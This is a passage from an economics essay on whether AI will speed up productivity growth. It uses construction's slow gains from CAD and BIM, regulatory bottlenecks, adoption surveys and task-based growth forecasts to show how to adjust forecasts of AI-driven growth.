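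Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning its processes. Recorded output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, so labour productivity drops by 5 percent, although the five are creating something valuable. If each year of redesign makes the other 95 workers 1 percent more productive, recorded productivity returns to its old level after a little over five years. After ten years the redesign is finished and the five return to ordinary production. Recorded productivity then jumps from 5 percent above the starting level to 10 percent above it, with no visible cause. The statistics understate growth at first and overstate it later, and a chart of recorded productivity is shaped like a J.

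The correction can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9 percent above the official level.

But the theory can't plausibly explain why recorded productivity grew so little over forty years of CAD. Hidden investment lowers recorded growth only while it takes up a growing share of a firm's effort. If that share stays at 5 percent, recorded productivity is 5 percent too low but its growth rate is correct. Construction firms would have needed a third of their workforce on unrecorded redesign by the end of the forty years to hide a true gain of 1 percent a year. Hiding a gain of 0.35 percent a year, about what free information work would have produced in the earlier example, would have taken 13 percent. Both shares are very unlikely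 in an industry that spends about 1 percent of its revenue on technology.

The J-curve is believable for BIM, but only because BIM's savings were so small. They probably came to around 2 percent of project costs at best, and spending 2 percent of the industry's effort on training and new procedures would be enough to hide them.

Factories that adopted AI early show a similar dip. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on its index of AI use had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44 percent, but only for businesses whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had AI skills on site. Inventories of half-finished goods rose and factories shed workers, which suggests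 real disruption and not just missing entries in the accounts. At older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked.

Early adopters that survived then grew faster. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. The AI was mostly prediction software of the kind factories used before chatbots. The researchers could not determine when gains overtook losses.

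Large companies show a J-curve in profits but not in productivity. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies at an early stage of adoption were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than those that had not adopted AI, while deep adopters were around 6 percent more profitable. Productivity, measured as revenue per employee, had no significant link with adoption. Only 5.7 percent of companies had adopted AI deeply even in 2025, and two-thirds of these were in the technology sector, so deep adopters may have been more profitable even without AI.

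### Dourado's argument about rules

A J-curve depends on firms being free to reorganise. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado (2023) argues that firms in several of the largest industries don't have that freedom, and that better AI would therefore change growth little.

He goes through four industries. In housing, local land-use policy drives costs in big cities, and he doubts that AI can change local politics. In energy, new solar farms, nuclear plants and transmission lines face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, he points to federal opposition to cutting freight-train crews by even one person, and to a ban on supersonic flight over the United States that had then lasted fifty years. In health, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, although he blames most of that on dysfunction within the industry, not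 on regulation. The one industry he is sure AI will disrupt is media, which makes up perhaps 2 percent of world output.

Dourado allows for some gains, such as better turbines, new battery materials and more effective drilling. He doubts that the decade of fast growth after 1995 supports the optimists, because he thinks China's opening to trade may explain it better than computers do. The two explanations overlap, since cheap imports would have helped large retail chains win customers, but trade alone doesn't explain why retail's gains were so concentrated in new stores.

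The usual reply is that fast growth would increase pressure to change the rules. If rules prevent a fifth of a country's potential growth, and that potential is 2 percent a year, they reduce growth by 0.4 points, and few voters notice. If AI raised potential growth to 20 percent, the same rules would reduce growth by 4 points, or $1.2 trillion in the first year for an economy of $30 trillion. Patients who knew that a cure for obesity was waiting for approval would demand it. Countries that changed their rules would grow faster, and others would copy them.

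That reply has a gap, because if blocked industries hold back growth, the fast growth that should create pressure for change never arrives. The pressure has to come from gains that people can see but cannot yet have, such as an untested drug or a robot taxi that is not allowed to leave its home city. Opponents of change will also have AI, which can write objections to a housing project as easily as it can write the application. Dourado notes that even modest telemedicine took a pandemic. That example supports either view, since the rules did change, but only in an emergency.

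Pressure seems most likely to work where one national regulator makes the decision and the benefit is obvious, as with medicines. It will probably work more slowly in house building, where decisions are local and existing residents, who vote, often prefer things as they are.

### How much of the economy resembles construction

An estimate of how much of the economy resembles construction needs criteria that do not depend on past productivity growth, or it will just select the worst performers again. Construction has two relevant features that AI working only on a screen does not remove. Most of the work happens at a particular place or on a particular person, and outsiders must approve new projects or products before anyone can sell them. Five industry groups have both features to a substantial degree. The GDP shares in the table are rounded recent figures, and the growth rates are Murray's.

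| Industry group | Share of US GDP | Labour productivity growth per year, 1987–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.3% | −0.7% |
| Private health care and education | about 9% | −0.6% |
| Utilities | about 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Transport and warehousing | about 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Mining, including oil and gas | about 1.5% | 2.3% |

Together they make up about a fifth of GDP. Productivity in four of the five grew more slowly than the private-sector average of 1.8 percent a year, so the criteria do help identify industries with slow productivity growth. Mining is the exception. Farming also takes place outdoors on varied sites, though it needs fewer approvals, and its productivity grew by 3.8 percent a year. Physical work therefore does not by itself make an industry's productivity stagnate.

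A broader definition would add housing rents, including the rent statisticians treat homeowners as paying themselves. These rents are about another tenth of GDP, and their real growth depends largely on building. Government would add roughly a further tenth, but statisticians value most of its output at cost, so its productivity record is not informative. The broad total is about two-fifths of GDP.

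If these sectors did not grow at all while everything else grew by 10 percent a year, the whole economy would at first grow by 8 percent on the narrow definition and 6 percent on the broad one. The Baumol effect could then lower the rate over time. Assuming zero growth is also too pessimistic, because hospitals and utilities employ many people in billing, scheduling and planning, which AI can do. So even the broad group could not hold growth near 2 percent at the outset unless the other three-fifths of the economy could not expand without it.

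### Construction as a supplier to AI

AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need cooling and a great deal of electricity. Slow construction of data centres or power plants could therefore limit how much AI people can use.

Some data centres have gone up quickly. Elon Musk's xAI says it got its Colossus site in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, after hearing that the job would take 24 months, and then doubled its size in another 92 days. It moved into an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines to supplement power from the grid. In Abilene, Texas, builders started on a new site in June 2024, and OpenAI was running early work there by September 2025.

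Clients pay for this speed because idle chips are expensive. If an operator owns $3 billion of chips that stay useful for five years, each month of waiting wastes about $50 million of their value, so it would be worth paying up to $300 million more for a building that opens six months sooner. A delay in opening a clinic rarely costs anyone that much.

Fast projects show that the physical work doesn't have to take years when a client pays for speed and approvals don't delay it. But builders may finish sooner by using bigger crews, so a fast project isn't evidence that they have become more productive.

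Electricity supply is harder to speed up. A data centre that relies on new power plants or transmission lines faces the delays and lawsuits that Dourado describes. By 2025 buyers of large gas turbines and transformers were also waiting years for delivery because of a shortage of factory capacity, not of builders. Data centres that install their own turbines avoid the wait for a grid connection but still have to wait for the equipment.

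Long lead times delay computing power more than they limit it, because companies can start many projects at once. If a site takes two years to build and four to get power, the computing available in 2030 depends on decisions made by 2026, so supply cannot respond quickly to a sudden improvement in AI. But newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an existing building can add computing power without expanding.

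### Dear buildings and national growth

Prices show the same split between machines and the buildings that house them. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) tracks the prices of equipment and structures (buildings and other fixed works) relative to prices in general. In the United States, computers cost less than a hundredth as much in 2020 as in 1970, and equipment as a whole cost 70 percent less. Offices cost 91 percent more and electric power structures 72 percent more.

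Choi and Lee then asked whether countries with cheaper capital goods become richer, using international price surveys from 1996 to 2021. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, worldwide changes each year, schooling, population and earlier income. Where equipment was 1 percent cheaper, income per person was about 0.28 percent higher, and five years later it was still about 0.24 percent higher. For structures, the differences were 0.06 percent and roughly zero, and neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

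The regressions cannot establish that the price of buildings doesn't matter, so growth forecasts cannot rely on them for reassurance. Rich countries pay high wages, which make buildings expensive. Choi and Lee report that the correlation between national income and the relative price of structures rose from 0.26 in 1996 to 0.66 in 2021. Expensive buildings could therefore do real harm that the regressions miss, because successful economies tend to have them.

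The equipment result has a weakness too. Today's equipment prices should not predict past income, and in the main test they barely do. But when Choi and Lee control for income ten years earlier instead of six, current equipment prices do predict income five years in the past, and that link is more than half as strong as the link to present income. Some of the association probably reflects richer countries getting cheaper equipment.

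Firms also adapt to expensive structures. Countries where structures cost 1 percent more invested about 0.63 percent less in them but 0.26 percent more in equipment. A company facing high rents, for example, can buy better machines for the floor space it already has.

Choi and Lee's growth model is less reassuring than their regressions. In the model, cheaper equipment has added 1.32 percentage points a year to growth in American output per person since 1970, while more expensive structures have subtracted 0.50. Most of that loss, 0.38 points, comes from firms having less building space. The other 0.12 points come from slower research, because laboratories cost more and there are fewer resources to spend on them.

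The 0.50 is larger than the 0.1 to 0.3 points estimated earlier for construction's drag, but it covers the whole rise in the price of structures, and Choi and Lee attribute only about half of the rise since 1996 to falling construction productivity. The 0.50 drops to about 0.4 points if firms can substitute more easily between types of capital and labour, and to about 0.25 if the official index misses as much quality improvement as in Garcia and Molloy's upper estimate. Falling construction productivity therefore probably accounts for between 0.1 and 0.25 points.

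Buildings do not have to be as expensive as they are in the United States. In the model, if American structures and equipment had followed the price trends of a typical high-income country, output per person would have grown 0.35 percentage points a year faster, with cheaper structures accounting for 0.29 points of that.

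## Comparing AI with CAD and BIM

Construction is a useful precedent for AI only to the extent that AI resembles the software the industry has tried. CAD and BIM stored a description of the building, but people still had to read it, check it and reconcile it with everyone else's. Present-day AI can do much of that reading and checking, but it can't do physical work on site unless someone builds it into a machine.

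Foundamental sorts the information work on a building into six operations: interpreting drawings, generating new content, verifying it against rules, normalising documents that arrive in different formats, reconciling versions that disagree, and translating one kind of document into another, such as a model into a list of quantities. CAD and BIM left most of this work to people because conventional software applies fixed rules, which work only on things that look the same each time.

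Drawings usually differ from firm to firm. One architect may mark a door with a quarter-circle and a number, and another with a code that refers to a list on another sheet. A program that counts quarter-circles misses every door in the second architect's drawings. An estimator recognises both, and so can an AI model trained on many kinds of drawing. The IFC file standard was meant to get every firm to describe a door in a compatible way, whereas AI can work with the drawings as they are.

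### What AI can take over

The AI column in the table lists what current models can do, which is more than most construction firms use them for.

| Step | CAD and BIM | AI in 2026 | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading drawings and contracts | Store them; count only what someone labelled consistently | Reads sheets, notes and clauses in mixed formats | Checking whatever affects the price |
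| Reconciling firms' models | BIM finds parts that overlap | Can also compare notes, lists and revisions | Deciding whose design changes and who pays |
| Checking building codes | Test rules that someone has programmed | Can compare the text of the code with the drawings | Approving the permit |
| Producing designs | Draw what the designer specifies | Drafts layouts and details from a brief | Choosing, reviewing and sealing |
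| Coordinating people | Share files and schedules | Drafts schedules, messages and orders | Negotiating and settling disputes |
| Physical work | None | None without a robot | Nearly all of it |

AI can save a lot of time in cost estimating. In a study summarised by OwnYourAI, a language model priced an electrical system from a BIM model. It matched 187 components, such as sockets and conduits, to entries in a cost database and adjusted for local prices. This took about 42 seconds, compared with two and a half to three and a half hours by hand, and the total of $13,946 differed from the manual estimate by 5.1 percent.

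The test was easy in one respect, because a BIM model already lists its components and the AI did not have to find sockets on a flat drawing. BIM also speeds up estimating without AI. The error matters because construction profit margins have averaged 1.6 percent. At that margin, a contractor that bid 5 percent too low on every package would lose money, although errors across dozens of packages would partly cancel out.

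BIM did little to help contractors compare bids. Suppose one plumber bids $480,000 but leaves out drilling through concrete, while another bids $505,000 with the drilling included. If the drilling costs $40,000, the higher bid is $15,000 cheaper overall, but the exclusion may appear only in a footnote. Foundamental gives the example of a contractor comparing thirty such bids. A language model can read all thirty and list what each one leaves out, and the contractor's staff can then confirm the few exclusions that would change the choice.

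Code checking is harder to hand over to AI. If a model makes 500 checks and gets 99 percent right, about five answers are wrong and nobody knows which. A reviewer who has to repeat all 500 saves no time. If the model cites the code clause and drawing sheet for each answer, the reviewer can confirm most of them quickly, but a problem the model missed will have no citation.

AI-generated designs attract more publicity than automated construction documents, but automating the documents could save more money. Dezeen's *Architects and engineers among professions most automatable by AI according to Anthropic* (2026) mentions a masterplan by Tim Fu, who says he used AI at every stage and has released renderings of it. Foundamental puts early design, when the architect settles the building's overall shape and floor plans, at about 15 percent of the design fee, and construction documents at about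 40 percent. If design takes 8.5 percent of a project's cost, free early design would save 1.3 percent of that cost and free construction documents would save 3.4 percent.

### What people use it for

*Labor Market Impacts of AI*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, compares what language models could do in each occupation with what people use Anthropic's model Claude for. The capability scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who gave a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. To measure usage, Anthropic counted the tasks that people use Claude for often enough at work, and gave half weight to those where Claude only assists.

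Computer and mathematical occupations have a capability score of 94 percent and actual coverage of 33 percent. Anthropic shows the other groups on a chart, and people read different values off it. For architecture and engineering, Dezeen puts capability at 70 percent, the architecture website Architizer at over 80 percent, and Monograph's *Why Architecture and Engineering Have the Most Untapped AI Potential* at about 85 percent. Dezeen and Architizer put actual coverage close to zero, and Monograph puts it at 5 percent. For the building trades, Nitchen's *The Biggest Lie in AEC Right Now* puts capability at about 15 percent and actual coverage at 2 percent.

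Architects and engineers can have coverage near zero and still use AI. According to DataDrivenAEC's *AI Adoption in AEC*, earlier Anthropic research found that architecture and engineering accounted for 4.5 percent of Claude conversations but only 1.7 percent of American workers. Construction accounted for 0.4 percent of conversations and 4.1 percent of workers. Designers and engineers may use Claude heavily for only a few tasks, or mostly as an assistant, and either would lower their coverage. The figures are only a rough guide to AI use by people who design buildings, because they leave out other companies' AI and the architecture and engineering category includes engineers who design cars and circuits.

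The capability scores are probably too low by now, because they describe the models of early 2023, but they allow a rough estimate of what AI could save. If AI doubled the speed of 70 to 85 percent of design tasks, design would take 35 to 42 percent less time. If design's share of project cost were the same as in PwC's two British projects, that would save about 3 to 5.5 percent of project cost. If AI also halved the cost of design errors, it would save about another 3.5 percent, for a total of roughly 6.5 to 9 percent.

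Anthropic suggests that AI usage trails capability because of legal constraints, the need for particular software, and the time people spend verifying results. All of these apply to building design. The study found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, though hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 may have slowed.

### What construction firms report

The contractor Suffolk and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expect much larger savings. *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction* (Thibault, 2026) reports that six uses of AI together can cut project costs by 17 to 20 percent and schedules by 22 to 25 percent. These savings are projected, not measured on finished buildings. *The six construction domains ripest for AI improvement* (Quirke, 2026) describes them as the two organisations' calculations, and *AI Could Cut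 Construction Costs by Up to 20%, Study Finds* (Jordan B., 2026) describes them as savings AI tools "could" produce.

The projection is at least twice the 6.5 to 9 percent that faster design and fewer errors might save. The rest has to come from the other uses, which include off-site manufacturing. That could save money without AI, so some of the projected gain may come from factories rather than AI. Suffolk also has a stake in the result, since it has built its business around AI.

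Anyone can check the projection against future statistics. If every builder achieved the full saving within three years, the same inputs would yield 20 to 25 percent more building, or 6 to 8 percent more each year. That is about as fast as American wholesale trade grew in its best decade. The British experience with BIM is a reason for caution, because PwC could document only a small fraction of the savings the government had reported.

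In an October 2026 survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group (BRG), more than two-thirds of North American respondents had invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years, and 37 percent had invested at least $1 million (Loria, *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, 2026). Only 15 percent said they had fully integrated it. Because of AI, 46 percent had changed how they organised teams, 38 percent had retrained staff, 18 percent had added jobs in some areas and 11 percent had cut them. BRG's *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI* (2026) calls the return on investment unclear.

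Kenny Ingram, who runs the construction business of the software company IFS, says he has seen no real evidence of companies using AI to reduce labour. He told Quirke (2026), in *‘Not being used to reduce labour’*, about a very large contractor that tried to automate purchasing with AI agents, could not make it work, and hired purchasing staff on its sites instead. Ingram sells software to the industry, so he had a commercial incentive to give a more positive account.

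Steady headcounts are weaker evidence against AI than they seem. BRG notes that builders are short of workers, and a firm that completes more projects with the same staff has become more productive. A survey of the hours each project takes would be better evidence.

Some surveys ask about time saved, but the answers are rough. The trade magazine Builder reports a 2026 survey by the home-improvement platform Houzz in which 52 percent of construction firms used AI for everyday tasks, up 20 percentage points in a year. Users said they saved an average of 4.7 hours a week. The survey's headline figure is a gain of $244,000 a year. At $50 an hour, that would take about 20 people each saving 4.7 hours a week, so the figure probably includes gains other than time saved or assumes a large staff. ForConstructionPros' *Industry Report Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Across Commercial Construction* reports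 a survey by another software vendor, ServiceTitan, in which 38 percent of contractors saw measurable results from AI, up from 17 percent in 2025.

Other surveys give lower or vaguer figures for use. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2025) cites a survey by the software company Bluebeam in which 27 percent of 1,000 professionals worldwide used AI in their operations. CIOB's *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports that 57 percent of British building firms were using AI more than they had a year earlier, while 22 percent did not use it at all. Most of these surveys could count an architect who asks a chatbot to tidy an email the same as one who has it check a set of drawings.

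Time savings in offices also apply to only part of the workforce. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, scored more than 18,000 tasks for exposure to generative AI and estimated that over 70 percent of construction employment is in jobs that are harder to automate. Construction Briefing's *Are we getting too excited about AI’s impact on construction?* reports that construction came second from bottom in the ranking of industries by likely benefit and adoption. If the other 30 percent of workers each saved Houzz's 4.7 hours out of a 40-hour week, the industry would save 3.5 percent of its hours, or 1.8 percent if only half of its firms used AI.

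Oxford Economics left robots out of its index, and its latest building figures are from 2023, so the estimate probably predates AI agents. But the index ranks industries by relative gains, so construction's low place doesn't imply small gains for the industries above it. The economist Salim Furth argued in *Hopefully, AI will create a perpetual housing crisis* (2023) that any invention large enough to transform building would have to transform most other fields even more. On that view, we would expect construction to make slow progress with AI even if AI raised growth quickly elsewhere.

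### Robots on site

AI could differ most from CAD and BIM in physical work, but that is also where it has changed least so far. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* describes pilots of machines that each do a single job, such as tying steel reinforcing bars or drilling ceilings for pipes and ducts. None has spread widely. Driverless pavers and rollers have done better in roadworks and groundworks. A road is long and fairly uniform, and the machine only has to follow it, whereas the inside of a building under construction changes every day.

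General-purpose robots could matter more, because one machine could do many jobs. Most of those under discussion are humanoids, shaped roughly like people so they can use the same doors, ladders and tools. They perform smoothly in factory demonstrations, but McKinsey points out that factories are orderly and the robot repeats one task. On building sites they still struggle with uneven ground and scaffolding. Researchers in Japan have built a humanoid that installs plasterboard by itself, though nobody has tested it widely.

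A robot's success rate determines whether it saves labour at all. Suppose a worker hangs a sheet of plasterboard in 15 minutes, and putting right a robot's failed attempt takes an hour. For 200 sheets, the manual job takes 50 hours:

| Robot's success rate | Failed sheets | Hours of repair | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 80 | none; 30 hours lost |
| 75% | 50 | 50 | none |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 40 hours |
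| 99% | 2 | 2 | 48 hours |

Below a 75 percent success rate, the robot makes the job slower. Even at 95 percent, the saving disappears if someone has to watch the robot for 40 hours, and McKinsey expects humanoids to need human oversight for the foreseeable future. If one worker could watch five robots at once, supervision would fall to eight hours per robot. The number of robots per supervisor is as important as the success rate, and demonstrations of a single robot do not show it.

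McKinsey thinks large-scale use of humanoids on building sites may be a decade away, but says recent advances could bring it forward. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030. On either timeline, robots would have little time to change the industry's total output by 2029. Robots still have the greatest long-run potential of any part of AI in construction, because most of the work and wages are on site.

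### Two readings of the next three years

Optimists can argue that AI removes the barrier that held back BIM. A firm got the full benefit of BIM only if its partners also used it and recorded their data properly. AI can read whatever the partners send, so an estimator can use it alone from the first day. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (2026), by the British surveyors' professional body RICS, adds that software firms have made AI easier to start using by building it into programs that surveyors already use every day.

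Adoption so far supports this. Houzz's figure for everyday use of AI rose by 20 points in one year, while BIM use took five years to rise 43 points in McGraw-Hill's North American surveys. Some employees already use AI without permission. *Contractors worry about 'shadow AI' use by employees* (Thibault, 2026) reports a survey by the law firm Jones Walker, which warns that staff who enter company information into unapproved AI services put bids and schedules at risk. Unapproved use is a danger for the firms, but it also suggests that people find the tools useful without any industry-wide agreement.

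Sceptics can answer that reading documents was only one barrier. A licensed professional still has to answer for AI's mistakes, officials still decide on permits, and the lowest bid still tends to win. Foundamental, which gives both readings, thinks the limit on new technology in this industry was never purely technical. Steve Jones of the research firm Dodge similarly says in Construction Executive's *New Survey Reveals Overwhelmingly Optimistic Results on the Use of AI* (2026) that AI's function "already far outpaces what construction's ready for now".

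AI may also need orderly data. Suffolk, one of the industry's most enthusiastic users, describes about 293 terabytes of structured construction data as the foundation of its AI work, and places AI engineers on its sites to find uses for AI. Few firms with a dozen employees could do the same. In Bluebeam's survey, 52 percent of respondents still used paper during design and 43 percent relied on physical signatures. AI can read paper records only after someone scans them.

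Competition could also absorb the time saved. Suppose a contractor spends 100 hours on each bid and wins one in six, so each job won takes 600 hours of estimating. If AI halves the time per bid, that falls to 300 hours. But if every rival has the same tool and they all bid twice as often, each wins one in twelve and the total returns to 600 hours. Clients may get slightly better prices from the extra bids, but contractors would need as many estimators as before. Designers could likewise spend their saved hours on more design options for the lobby, as they may have done with CAD.

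The optimistic column's predictions for the end of 2029 assume that half of the industry gets the full saving of 6.5 to 9 percent by then, while the sceptical column's predictions assume that AI repeats BIM's modest results.

| Measure | If AI removes the old barrier | If the pattern repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Design hours for a comparable building | about a fifth lower | little change, with more revisions |
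| Design fees | falling, fastest for standard buildings | flat |
| Estimating hours per job won | clearly lower | little change, with more bids |
| Time to obtain a permit | shorter where officials use AI too | unchanged, or longer if applications multiply |
| Cost of an average project | 3 to 5% lower | 0 to 2% lower |
| Construction's labour productivity growth | up by perhaps half a point a year | near zero |

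The last row is the least useful for telling the readings apart. Half a point a year is well within the uncertainty in construction's price indexes, and much of the saving would be recorded under design firms rather than construction. A forecaster relying on the sector's productivity figures could still be unable to tell in the 2030s which reading is right.

We should be able to tell sooner from hours and fees in design and estimating offices. So far, adoption has resembled the optimists' forecast, but measured savings have resembled the sceptics'. The first years of a J-curve would look the same. If most architects' offices use AI in 2029 but a four-storey clinic still takes as many hours to design as it does now, the J-curve explanation will be much harder to defend.

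## Adjusting a forecast of AI-driven growth

A forecast of AI-driven growth combines several judgements, and construction's record with digital tools bears on only some of them. It is safer to revise those judgements individually and recalculate the forecast than to subtract a percentage point from the growth rate. A forecaster who reads about CAD and BIM and makes that flat deduction can't say which judgement has changed, or whether the forecast already allowed for weak productivity gains.

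### The procedure

1. Begin with a level of income, not a growth rate. Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then converting the answer. Twice as rich works out at 4.7 percent a year, and ten times as rich at 16.6 percent.
2. Split the forecast into speed of adoption, size of gain and ceiling. Adoption is how much of the work that AI could do it will be doing by a given date. The gain is how much cheaper AI makes each task. The ceiling is how far output could rise if AI did everything within its reach for nothing.
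3. Sort output by what limits it.
4. Choose an elasticity of substitution (σ) and a delay.
5. Compute a range by changing one input at a time.
6. Write down in advance which evidence would change each input.

For the sorting, four kinds of work are enough:

| What limits output | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Little, because results are easy to check | Software, billing, customer support | Fast group now |
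| An accountable person must approve the result | Building design, audits, diagnosis | Fast group after a delay |
| Physical work in varied places | Site work, nursing, repairs | Slow group until robots can do it |
| Land or permission | Housing in restricted cities, power lines | Slow group, with or without robots |

Construction includes all four kinds of work, from estimating to zoning, so putting the whole industry in the slow group would understate what AI can do for its office work.

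A reasonable central value for σ is 0.5. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses this value, which it traces to an estimate of how easily three broad groups of occupations replace one another. It also cites other estimates, both below and above 1. A forecaster can use 0.3, the value Jones prefers in his work with Tonetti, as the low case and 0.9 as the high case.

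The length of the delay is a matter of judgement. After AutoCAD's release, it took about nine years for American architects to make half their drawings with CAD. AI is spreading faster, so five years is a cautious choice for work that needs new rules or new habits.

### A worked example

Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in activities that make up 40 percent of spending, and by 1 percent in the other 60 percent. The slow group could include the two-fifths of GDP that depends on particular places, approvals, housing or government, plus another fifth of mixed work such as shops and restaurants. Ten percent a year is fast but has precedents. Output per hour in American wholesale trade grew by 6.6 percent a year in its best decade, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP in the computer industry has grown by 12.8 percent a year since 1987.

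Growth starts near 4.5 percent. After 20 years, the fast group is 6.7 times as productive as at the start and the slow group 1.2 times, so the relative price of the fast group's output has fallen by a factor of about 5.5. With σ = 0.5, people buy only 2.35 times as much of it relative to other things, so its share of spending falls from 40 to 22 percent. Weighting the two groups' growth rates of 10 and 1 percent by their new shares gives overall growth of about 2.9 percent, after allowing for the share's continuing fall during the year.

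The table changes one input at a time. For comparison, an economy growing 2 percent a year is 1.49 times as large after 20 years.

| Case | Growth at the start | Growth after 20 years | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case (10%, 1%, σ = 0.5) | 4.5% | 2.9% | 2.06 |
| σ = 0.3 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.95 |
| σ = 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 2.33 |
| Five years at 2%, then the central case | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.95 |
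| Fast group at 20% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 2.71 |
| Slow group at 5% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 3.66 |

The slow group's growth rate matters most. Raising it from 1 to 5 percent adds far more output than doubling the fast group's growth rate, and it is the only change that keeps growth above 6 percent after two decades. The choice of σ matters much less over this period, although economists argue about it more.

The pessimistic choices together (σ = 0.3, a five-year delay and no growth in a fifth of the economy) give an output of 1.81, or average growth of 3 percent a year. With σ = 0.9, no delay and 5 percent annual growth in the slow group, output reaches 3.81, or 6.9 percent a year. Both results assume that the fast group improves by 10 percent a year, and a forecaster who doubts that rate could vary it too.

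Construction's record affects the forecast through the growth rate assumed for the slow group. About a fifth of GDP comes from industries that, like construction, depend on particular places and on approvals. If that fifth has zero growth instead of 1 percent, overall growth starts at 4.3 percent instead of 4.5 and falls to 2.6 percent instead of 2.9. After 20 years, output is 5 percent lower. If the broader two-fifths has zero growth, output is 10 percent lower. These losses matter, but they are much smaller than the difference in output between the slow group growing at 1 percent and at 5 percent.

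### Forecasts built task by task

Several well-known forecasts are already broken into components. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is an extra 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year for ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.68 points a year from the same formula. The formula multiplies the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to hand over to AI, the saving on each task, and labour's share of the value. For Acemoglu that is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, a total gain of 0.66 percent over the ten years.

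The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026, compares these inputs with those of Korinek and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030. The table shows the savings in those scenarios converted into percentage cuts in cost.

| Forecast | Tasks AI could affect | Share of them AI does | Saving per task | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
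| Acemoglu, over 10 years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, over 10 years | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, over 6 years | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, over 6 years | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.51 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, over 6 years | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.10 points |

The modest scenario uses nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast and produces about the same total gain. Its annual rate is higher mainly because the gain is spread over six years instead of ten.

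Aghion and Bunel's 2024 estimate of AI-driven growth is about ten times Acemoglu's. Different assumptions about which tasks AI could affect account for a factor of 3, adoption for 2.2 and the saving per task for 1.5. The construction record bears mostly on adoption, since firms were slow to use tools that needed their partners' cooperation. A forecaster who found that record completely persuasive could replace Aghion and Bunel's adoption figure of 50 percent with Acemoglu's 23 percent. That would cut Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to about 0.31 percentage points a year, still more than four times Acemoglu's.

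Both estimates are dated in that their inputs reflect how economists saw AI in 2024. Keeping Acemoglu's cautious assumption that 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, but using Aghion and Bunel's figures for adoption and savings, gives 0.21 percentage points a year, three times his original estimate.

The formula also leaves out investment. In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13.4 percent by 2030, but GDP rises by 32 percent, mainly because firms add capital when machines can do more of the work. GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent in that scenario and that AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, compared with 4 percent in the modest scenario and 12 percent in the substantial one.

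Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI, and the median answers put GDP about 8 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out advances in robotics. A forecaster looking further ahead therefore has to supply the slow group's growth rate separately.

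### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti look much further ahead. In their model, research produces ideas that improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model for two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same tasks. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where that gap was 9.5 points.

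According to the March 2026 version of the paper, if past patterns continue, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. If every sector behaves like computing, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These figures are still changing. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, the gain by 2060 was 19 percent. In slides Jones presented in May, it was about 15 percent, with growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the computing case. A forecaster should cite the version's date along with the number.

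Whether growth explodes depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly each round of automation feeds the next. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit. They give a rough formula for it:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth in total output

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the historical trend continues, the rate is 1.7 percent, so Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1. In the computing case, the rate is 4 percent and Φ is about 2.

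In the historical case, Φ is therefore right at the boundary of 1. Using σ = 0.5 in the same formula raises Φ to 1.3, while halving the automation rate lowers it to about 0.6. Economists don't know σ or the automation rate well enough to say whether Φ is above or below 1, and the estimate of the automation rate relies on answers from an AI tool.

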